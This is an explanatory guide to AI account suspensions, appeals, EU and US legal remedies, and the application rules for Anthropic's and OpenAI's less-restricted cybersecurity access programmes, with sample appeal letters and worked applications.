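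Reviewers can make mistakes too, especially if they see the same evidence that led to the original decision. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security staff described pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs. The CVs contained terms such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development". OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with a standard reply that ruled out further appeals. A person may have read the appeal, although the recruiter took the standard reply as a sign that nobody had. Only the recruiter's side is public. But a reviewer who saw the flagged terms and knew nothing about the jobs could easily have upheld the ban.

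OpenAI and Google do not seem to publish comparable worldwide totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* includes counts of government data requests and child safety reports, along with separate reports required by EU law. The complaint figures in those EU reports are not closely comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it counts warnings as suspensions and that a single piece of content can lead to several recorded actions.

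### Two mass suspensions

On 5 June 2026, a technical fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake on its status page, restored access and began to fix the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring service's log, records that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes and that the restored users received an email.

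Some people may have stayed locked out for longer. In *Account Deactivated*, forum user rvarella, who had read about a bug the week before, complained that OpenAI was still denying appeals without explanation. OpenAI's support account confirmed that a bug, apparently the same one, had wrongly deactivated accounts, and told anyone still affected to open a support ticket.

Google's suspensions in February 2026 were less clearly wrongful, because the users had broken a rule. They had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent made by another developer, to Google's coding tool Antigravity, using sign-in tokens meant only for Google's own products. Google treated this as abuse, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users lost their entire Google accounts, including YouTube. Varun Mohan, a Google executive, said that a surge in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others and that Google had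 to act quickly. He also said that people who had not known about the rule might be able to regain access.

In the forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a Google representative later announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts. One user in the thread, who did conservation work for a non-profit, had corrected the offending setting the evening before the block but still lost access. Google kept its rule, but the mass reversal suggests it came to see the penalty as too severe for people who had broken the rule by accident.

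Both companies restored accounts in bulk, without waiting to decide each appeal, so counts of successful appeals may miss many corrected mistakes. A user who suddenly loses an account should check the company's status page and forum before writing a detailed appeal, since the cause may be a fault that the company is already fixing.

### A worked example

A strong appeal gives the reviewer information that the original system didn't have. The following letter is invented, with a situation like the recruiter's.

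> I am appealing against the deactivation of my account on 12 November 2026. My user ID is user-4821 and my organisation ID is org-7730. Your email gives the reason as "Cyber Abuse". I think this refers to 9–11 November, when I uploaded 34 CVs to compare them with a job description. I recruit security staff for Harrow Lane Recruitment. The CVs mention "exploit development" because the candidates test computer systems for a living, with their clients' permission. I asked ChatGPT to summarise each person's experience. I did not ask it to write or carry out an attack. You can find the job advert on our client's careers page [link], our company in the public register under number [number], and my name on our staff page [link]. I can also send a CV with the personal details removed. Nobody else has used the account, as far as I know. Please restore my account and credit the subscription days I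 have lost. If you uphold the decision, please tell me which rule I broke and roughly when, and let me export my data.

The letter identifies the decision, quotes the notice, and offers an innocent explanation for the words that probably triggered the ban. If the writer didn't know the cause, it would be better to say so than to guess. The evidence is easy to check. Anthropic's advice to applicants for its cybersecurity programme is useful here too. The company prefers public registers and working links, wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, and says that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. In the last paragraph, the writer asks for a specific remedy or, failing that, enough information to write a better second appeal.

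Google Cloud customers may have to be much briefer. A developer reported in *Requesting Help* that the appeal form allowed only 500 characters. If the same recruiter had built a screening tool on Gemini, this version would answer all of Google's questions in a little over 400:

> You suspended our project cv-match-219 (billing account 01AB23) on 12 November, citing "malicious activity". This happened because our tool sent security testers' CVs to Gemini for summaries, and the CVs name attack techniques. The use was intentional and lawful, and nobody compromised the project. We have paused the tool and replaced the API key. The advert is at [link]. Please restore the project or tell us which clause we broke.

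### How much the company should explain

The main argument for short explanations is that someone who learns which phrase or pattern led to a ban can avoid it on the next account. Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its hidden safeguards on Fable 5. OpenAI gives no reason for withholding the details of its Daybreak checks, but it may have the same concern.

Critics reply that a company can name the kind of violation without revealing how it detected it, and that this helps innocent users far more than guilty ones. A criminal who writes ransomware already knows which rule it broke, but a recruiter may not know that a pile of CVs looks like an attack. Companies already name the category in some cases. Claude's API returns one, such as "cyber" or "bio", with many blocks, and OpenAI told the recruiter that the problem was "Cyber Abuse". But the developer whose Google project was suspended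 in July got only a general statement about violating the terms of service, with no clause, date or description of the conduct, and had to search all of their code for a possible cause.

More precise explanations carry more risk. An attacker could send one suspicious request a day from each of several accounts and use the exact dates in the ban notices to work out which requests the company had detected. If a company has uncovered a network of linked accounts or a forged passport, even naming the category could show the people responsible which part of their disguise failed. Companies have good reason to say less in such cases, but not to send everyone a vague notice.

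An innocent user sometimes needs to know more than the category of the alleged violation to appeal. The Codex subscriber who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning knew the category but still couldn't work out what to contest. An approximate date and the product name would have shown the user which session to explain.

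## Legal rights to reasons and review

No general law in the EU or the United States requires an AI company to explain every request it blocks. When an automated system suspends someone's account in the EU, that person can turn to broader laws, mainly data protection law. In the US, the outcome usually depends on the company's contract. Courts have rarely applied these laws to AI services, so the closest precedents concern social networks, credit scores and ride-hailing apps.

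### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services moderate what their users provide. The text published by the Council of the EU places some duties on every "intermediary service", a category that includes internet access providers, hosting services and search engines. Under Article 14, they all have to describe their restrictions in their terms and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately. The rights that would help a suspended user most apply to fewer services:

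| Provision | Services covered | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17, statement of reasons | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request | A specific explanation by the time the restriction starts |
| Article 20, internal complaints | Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public | At least six months to complain free of charge, and a decision that isn't left to software alone |
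| Article 21, out-of-court settlement | Online platforms | A non-binding decision from an independent body, normally within 90 days |

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless their platform is very large.

Article 17 covers suspensions that a company imposes because a user's information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The company must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why the information broke that rule. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. Many current notices would not meet these requirements. No AI Lockout reproduces part of a Claude suspension notice that cited "an internal investigation of suspicious signals" and a policy but did not identify any act by the user. This is one family's account, but if Article 17 applied, such a notice would not be specific enough.

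Under Article 21, the user chooses a certified settlement body and pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform has to take part in good faith but can reject the result, and the user can still go to court.

### Whether a chatbot is covered

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

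ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA does not give suspended users the right to a complaint procedure, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines separately. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the chat function does not necessarily search the web and that its status is still undecided. They see a case for including it in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system", but a risk assessment would not settle individual users' disputes.

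A suspended user would therefore have to show that the chatbot is also a hosting service. ChatGPT and Claude fit the definition of hosting because they store conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them. The companies could answer that people use a chatbot to generate text and that storage is incidental. The definition has no express exception for incidental storage, so the user's argument is reasonable but untested.

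It is harder to show that a chatbot is an online platform, because a private conversation does not reach the public. Some chatbots let users publish a conversation through a link, but the definition excludes public sharing that is only a minor feature of another service. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists certified bodies and their specialities, and no entry mentions an AI chatbot. Platform Control, which works in German and English, planned to cover all very large online *platforms* from May 2026, a category that excludes designated search engines.

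An API is harder to classify as a hosting service than a chat app is. It may only process a request and return an answer, and with zero data retention the provider stores neither. An API that stores files for its customers could count as hosting them. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission has also suggested large AI models could come under the DSA when a company builds them into an already designated service. That route would not cover the same model when a developer uses it directly.

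Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 17 fits an account suspension better than it fits a single blocked request. A user could argue that a fallback suspends the service "in part", but no ruling supports this yet. The article doesn't help someone whose application for trusted access fails, because the company has not suspended anything.

### Automated decisions and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. It protects individuals, including freelancers, but not companies.

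The article makes an exception if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The reviewer does not have to change the decision.

EU data protection regulators explained "similarly significant" in guidelines adopted in 2018. They consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, has long-lasting effects, or excludes or discriminates against them. Their examples include decisions that deny someone a job opportunity, and the GDPR mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Losing access to a recipe chatbot for a week would be unlikely to qualify, but permanently losing a tool that someone's income depends on might.

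The EU Court of Justice read the word "decision" broadly in SCHUFA, a German case from December 2023. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had calculated a person's score, and a lender then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

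In February 2025, the same court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her personal data had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

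These rulings could help security professionals when an automated check refuses them access to a programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak. If the AI company almost always follows an identity-checking firm's pass or fail result, SCHUFA suggests that this result could itself count as the decision. If the firm accepts the applicant but the AI company's own system then refuses them, as one researcher's account suggests happened with Daybreak, the claim is against the AI company. In that case, OpenAI's policy that its support staff can neither override a refusal nor give details of the checks would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, unless another team offers a real review.

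Much would depend on how badly the refusal affects the applicant, who would need evidence of harm, such as a client contract that required the restricted model. OpenAI could argue that the applicant has lost nothing because the ordinary models remain available, but being refused a loan can also affect someone significantly without taking away anything they already had. Losing an existing account altogether would usually be easier to present as significant.

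The best precedent for account suspensions is an April 2023 ruling by Amsterdam's appeal court. The court held that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because human involvement had been little more than symbolic. An AI company would therefore need to show that a reviewer could and did consider the case. However, the drivers depended on Uber for work more directly than most professionals depend on a chatbot.

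Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package the EU is negotiating. The Commission's proposal would have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. An early text from the member states dropped the proposed restructuring of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A draft report from two European Parliament committees also largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes talks with Parliament as the next step. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

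### EU rules for business users

Developers might expect more help from the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects businesses that reach consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. These services must give a business user reasons for a suspension, and usually 30 days' notice before ending its access altogether. Larger services must also have an internal complaints system.

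The regulation probably does not cover a developer who buys access to a model and builds it into an app, because the AI company supplies a component but doesn't bring the developer and the consumer together. If the AI company ran a store in which developers offered their own services to consumers, a developer removed from that store would have a much better claim than one who had lost API access.

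Even this protection may disappear. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* confirms that the Digital Omnibus would repeal the P2B Regulation. In *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, Göhsl (2026) objects that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, relies on that regulation for definitions. The member states had broadly agreed on this part of the package by mid-2026, but the repeal was not yet law in late October.

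### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 17 of the DSA or Article 22 of the GDPR. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it has no similar rule for access to AI models. Constitutional free speech rights do not apply to a private company's refusal either, because they restrict only the government.

The contract is the remaining possible source of rights for the user, but online services commonly reserve the right to suspend an account when they believe the user has broken the rules or created a risk. A user can argue that the company used this discretion in bad faith, but courts rarely let that argument override clear wording. In 2021, a California appeal court rejected a journalist's contract and consumer claims over a permanent Twitter ban. The court relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims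 about moderating other people's content. It is unclear how far this protection extends to an AI company, whose product generates its own answers.

The contract may also keep the dispute out of court. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms required US users to take most disputes to private arbitration and to give up class actions, although they could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. An arbitrator can still issue an order or award compensation, but the decision seldom creates a public precedent for other users. Business terms often differ from consumer ones, so the rules for a dispute depend on which version the customer accepted.

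Consumer law is more promising when a company misdescribes what it sells. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* describes a lawsuit in which a customer alleged that Anthropic's most expensive subscriptions provided much less usage than advertised. The allegations are unproven and do not concern a suspension. A suspended subscriber could make a related claim if the company promised a refund for unused time but kept the money, though winning would not necessarily restore the account.

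Discrimination law could apply if a company refused someone access because of their race, for example, and California also bans several other kinds of discrimination by businesses. The user would generally have to prove that the company discriminated intentionally, which is difficult without access to its records, and showing that a classifier is badly calibrated is not enough on its own. Occupation is less clearly protected. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy lawyer could sue a payment company over terms that excluded his profession, but it did not decide whether the exclusion was unlawful.

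Lawsuits by suspended AI users are hard to find. In the best-known court order on an AI account, a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her. She also alleged that OpenAI had once deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it the next day after human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

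The case gives companies a reason to be cautious about granting appeals. A company that wrongly restores an account may face a claim from an injured third party, while its contract offers some protection if it wrongly keeps an account closed.

### A security tester in Germany

Suppose a freelancer in Leipzig tests online shops for security flaws, with the owners' written permission. She uses ChatGPT to draft test code. An automated system suspends her account for "Cyber Abuse", and OpenAI rejects her appeal with a standard reply. She misses a deadline and loses a client.

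| Claim | Assessment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of her personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Strong | OpenAI may withhold details that would harm others' rights |
| Human review and explanation (GDPR, Articles 22 and 15) | Promising but untested | She must show a serious effect, and OpenAI may say a person was involved |
| Statement of reasons (DSA, Article 17) | Untested | ChatGPT's chat function has to count as hosting |
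| Complaint and settlement (DSA, Articles 20 and 21) | Weak | ChatGPT would have to be an online platform |
| Reinstatement under German contract law | Uncertain | The precedents concern social networks, and German law may not apply |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Very weak | She doesn't sell to consumers through ChatGPT |
| Compensation for the lost client | Weak | She must prove a breach of the law and that it cost her the client |

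She should start with a data request, because it costs nothing and doesn't require proof that the decision was automated. OpenAI normally has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. The request could read:

> Please send me the personal data you used when you suspended my account on 3 November, including the messages your systems flagged. Please also tell me whether a person considered the case before the suspension, and how the flagged messages led to it. I rely on this account for my work, and I ask for a human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. I can show that I had permission for the tests.

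If the answer is inadequate, she can complain to the data protection authority in Saxony or sue in Germany under the GDPR. The authority may have to pass the case to its counterpart in the country where the company has its main EU base. She can also report a suspected breach of Article 17 to the Bundesnetzagentur, which enforces the DSA in Germany.

German contract law could give a user her account back. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken*, a ruling of 17 March 2026, Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) ordered a social network to restore a user's account. The court found the network's terms invalid because they did not guarantee users a hearing. Before suspending the account, the network should have told the user why, let him respond and then decided again. The court treated permanent deactivation as termination without notice, for which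 the network had to prove good cause. The network could not prove it because it had deleted the post in question.

If OpenAI's terms lacked a similar hearing procedure, the freelancer could argue that its suspension clause was invalid too. German law protects business customers as well as consumers from unfair standard terms, but businesses can agree to another country's law more freely than consumers can. The Munich court also weighed the user's freedom to communicate on a social network, a consideration that matters less for a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI could also argue that suspected hacking justifies acting first and hearing the user afterwards. The Munich court similarly allowed the network to remove possibly criminal posts temporarily while it checked them.

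Court action can also be slow. The Munich user lost his account in September 2022 and won it back on appeal three and a half years later. He also had to pay 64% of the costs because many of his other claims failed. Seeking an urgent injunction can be faster. In OLG Bamberg (2025), a user seeking the return of three suspended video channels won in part, eight months after the platform had blocked one of them. Even that would probably be too late to save the freelancer's contract, so she would need another tool to finish the job while she pursued her claims.

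## Applying for less-restricted cybersecurity access

People whose security work keeps triggering safeguards can apply to have those safeguards loosened. Anthropic does this through the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI through Daybreak, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier of either programme, while the more permissive tiers are for organisations. Google does not seem to have an equivalent with published tiers and entry rules. In April 2025 it offered selected organisations and researchers Sec-Gemini v1, a separate experimental security model, but this did not loosen the safeguards on ordinary Gemini models.

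### The tiers of Anthropic's programme

Many developers don't need the programme. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. People are more likely to need approval when their work resembles an attack, such as running an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. Until October 2026, every member had the same level of access. Anthropic now offers three tiers, which cover Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and newer models in those families.

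| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
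| Plan | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of the team's standing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so an approved individual can now use the successors to the restricted Mythos 5 on an ordinary paid subscription. Members can choose from the same Mythos models in every tier, but the tier determines which requests the safeguards allow. Members may still encounter some refusals and blocks on permitted work because Anthropic is adjusting the safeguards.

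Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The bans apply even to people who own the target. A company that wants to test whether its website would survive a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic, will therefore need another tool.

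Applicants for Defense Access must also confirm that they meet basic account security requirements, which Anthropic will tighten on 15 December 2026. Red Team Access has stricter security requirements, and the evidence required depends on the applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
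| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months |
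| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

CVE is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a number, and a CVE credit names the person or organisation that found one. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. Anthropic warns that fitting one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

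Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not qualify an organisation for this tier, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators.

An owner or administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, from the account where it will use the access. A company's Claude account and its Claude Console account, which it uses for the API, count as separate organisations, so it is easy to apply from the wrong one. The applicant must also choose between business and individual verification. A penetration testing firm that chooses individual verification by mistake can only get Defense Access, and it cannot edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

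### Refusal and reapplication

An organisation that applies for a higher tier may receive a lower one first. For example, if it already qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest of the application. An applicant who is granted no tier can still use the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly if the applicant's situation has changed or they have found stronger evidence.

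Anthropic describes no separate appeal on the current programme page. In July 2026, the page still had an appeals section, in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applications incorrectly and linked to a form for contesting the decision. The change matters most to applicants whose evidence was good the first time, because an appeal reviewer would consider whether the first decision was wrong, and whoever reviews a new application doesn't have to. Anthropic promises to email a decision but does not promise to give reasons, so a rejected applicant may have to guess which document fell short. For someone who used the wrong account, reapplying could well be quicker than an appeal.

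Better documents may not help every applicant. In an October version of the page, Anthropic said an organisation might be ineligible if its main business was not defensive, or if its legal environment created a risk that it could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It has since removed this explanation but may still apply the same criteria.

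Anthropic may narrow or withdraw an approved member's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Three applications under Anthropic's rules

The first applicant is a bug hunter who works alone, looking for flaws in companies' websites and collecting the rewards, or bounties, that they pay for reports. She can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID, a phone with a camera and a description of her work, which could read:

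> I look for security flaws in web applications under public bug bounty programmes, mainly those of two payment companies. I would use Claude to read their published code, reproduce suspected flaws on my own test server and write reports. I follow each programme's rules on scope and disclosure. My public profile uses the name on my passport and lists 14 accepted reports: [link].

This fits the purpose of Defense Access, because she wants to confirm flaws and report them. If she wrote that she mainly wanted to develop exploits, she would be describing Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. The link is optional in this tier, but Anthropic says evidence it can check independently speeds up a review. She can use her access for her own bounty research, but not for client work.

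Setting up a company would not help her reach the higher tier at first, because her existing CVE credits are in her own name and the company would be too new for the smaller-firm route. The company would need a new credit, or another of the listed proofs, in its own name.

The second applicant is a penetration testing firm that registered eight months ago. It has three certified testers, a website and a recent client report, so it meets every condition for a smaller firm except the one-year minimum age. However, the firm found a flaw in a file-sharing program in September, and the CVE entry credits the firm by name. That single credit lets it apply as an established testing firm, a route with no minimum age. The application should include a link to the public entry:

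> We are applying as a penetration testing firm. CVE entry [number], published in September 2026, credits Tarn Security Ltd, the name on our business registration. Our three testers test web applications and internal networks with authorisation. We need Red Team Access because Claude blocks our requests to develop exploits for flaws we have found.

If the entry credited only the founder, the firm would have to wait four months or obtain another proof. Anthropic also doesn't define "recent", so an older credit might not count. The rule makes it easy for a firm with one good discovery to qualify, but hard for a competent firm that tests clients' private systems and has nothing it can publish. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find a flaw, but it is weak evidence that the firm stays within what a client has permitted.

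The firm should allow more than two weeks before it promises anything to clients. Red Team Access covers the firm's own systems, but work for customers needs a second approval, which the firm can apply for only after the first. Anthropic's target for the second approval is about one week. The firm may receive Defense Access sooner, which would cover work such as malware analysis on its own systems.

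The third applicant is a large private hospital with five employees who test its networks by imitating attackers. They should apply for Red Team Access as an in-house team. The hospital must prove it has a security programme. Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity disclosures in its most recent annual report, an up-to-date certificate or audit report under the ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II standards, or a bug bounty programme that has paid rewards for at least a year. If the hospital has none of these, it can instead cite a security obligation that applies to its sector, because it operates critical infrastructure. One example is the rules for electronic patient data under US health privacy law, though Anthropic does not list the obligations it accepts. The hospital also needs to show its listing in a sector registry.

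The rest of the application might read:

> [Name] leads our five-member internal red team. Two members hold the OSCP certification. The chief information security officer and the head of any affected clinical department approve every test in writing before it begins. We attach our current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and our entry in the national register of health care providers. We want to test whether an attacker who stole a nurse's password could reach patient records.

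To qualify for Specialized Access, the hospital would have to identify authorised work that Red Team Access does not allow. It should not apply just because lives depend on its systems. The bans that apply in every tier limit how realistic its tests can be. The team could show that an intruder can reach the servers that hold patient records, but could not use Claude to destroy the data or shut down the network. If the hospital hires an outside firm to run its tests, that firm should apply instead.

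A publicly owned hospital's testers may qualify as a government red team. If Anthropic accepts them as one, they don't need to prove that the hospital has a security programme. It would be sensible to ask about this before applying, since the hospital can't correct the form afterwards.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic offered Mythos models more widely. Organisations joined by invitation and could not qualify by meeting published criteria. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation.

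Mythos Preview's main attraction was its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Modern browsers and operating systems use sandboxes to limit the damage an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to reliably break through these sandboxes.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox and took part in the project, reported the clearest measured result. It said in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. The two searches were not a controlled comparison, so the newer model may not account for all of the difference. The total also doesn't show how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used.

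Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into the revised programme's Specialized Access tier without requiring them to reapply for current models, and their existing access continues under the old terms. Any other organisation that wants this tier has to go through the full review.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only part of the programme, and OpenAI offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

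In April, OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and gave members of the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations. Most were large companies, such as Bank of America, Cloudflare and Goldman Sachs, and several had also joined Project Glasswing.

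GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. OpenAI asked for a working exploit and instructions for using it. With default access, a safeguard flagged the request or GPT-5.5 offered safer help, such as a scanner to find affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live target. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and verified it on a test server.

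At first, the specialised models were mainly more permissive. OpenAI did not expect the May preview to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security task. It released a more capable version in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that this version scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The new model refused very few of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of them. However, it scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports.

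The release of GPT-6 Astra in September changed which models most members could use with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers received the model first. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so people outside the programme may find it stricter than the standard settings suggest.

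The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI reports that it outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Organisations without access now miss out on better performance as well as fewer refusals.

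### What Blue and Red members can use

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams. It covers work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and controlled vulnerability research. The tiers also differ in which models they cover:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
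| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
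| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Some Red organisations also still use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will remove from the API on 1 February 2027.

An individual with Daybreak Blue can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as a customer who never applied. To get fewer refusals, they have to switch to an older or less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI said in November that it was working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers, but so far it has done so only for Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individuals with Defense Access use Mythos models with adjusted safeguards. This could be a reason for a bug hunter working alone to try Anthropic first, although neither company has published a comparison of how often members of the two tiers meet refusals.

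In September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, with thousands of defenders across them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The organisations included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. One company can have several workspaces, so the number of companies may be lower than 2,000. The total also does not separate Blue from Red or include the number of applicants OpenAI turned down. Anthropic gives no membership figure on its programme page.

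### Applying for Daybreak

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before the identity check, OpenAI requires them to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords and emailed codes with at least two secure ways to sign in. One of these must be a physical security key, and software passkeys do not count as one. The applicant then saves a set of recovery keys, signs in again, verifies their identity and registers the physical key for Daybreak. Anyone who loses all their keys may be locked out of the account permanently, so a spare is worth buying. Completing these steps does not guarantee approval.

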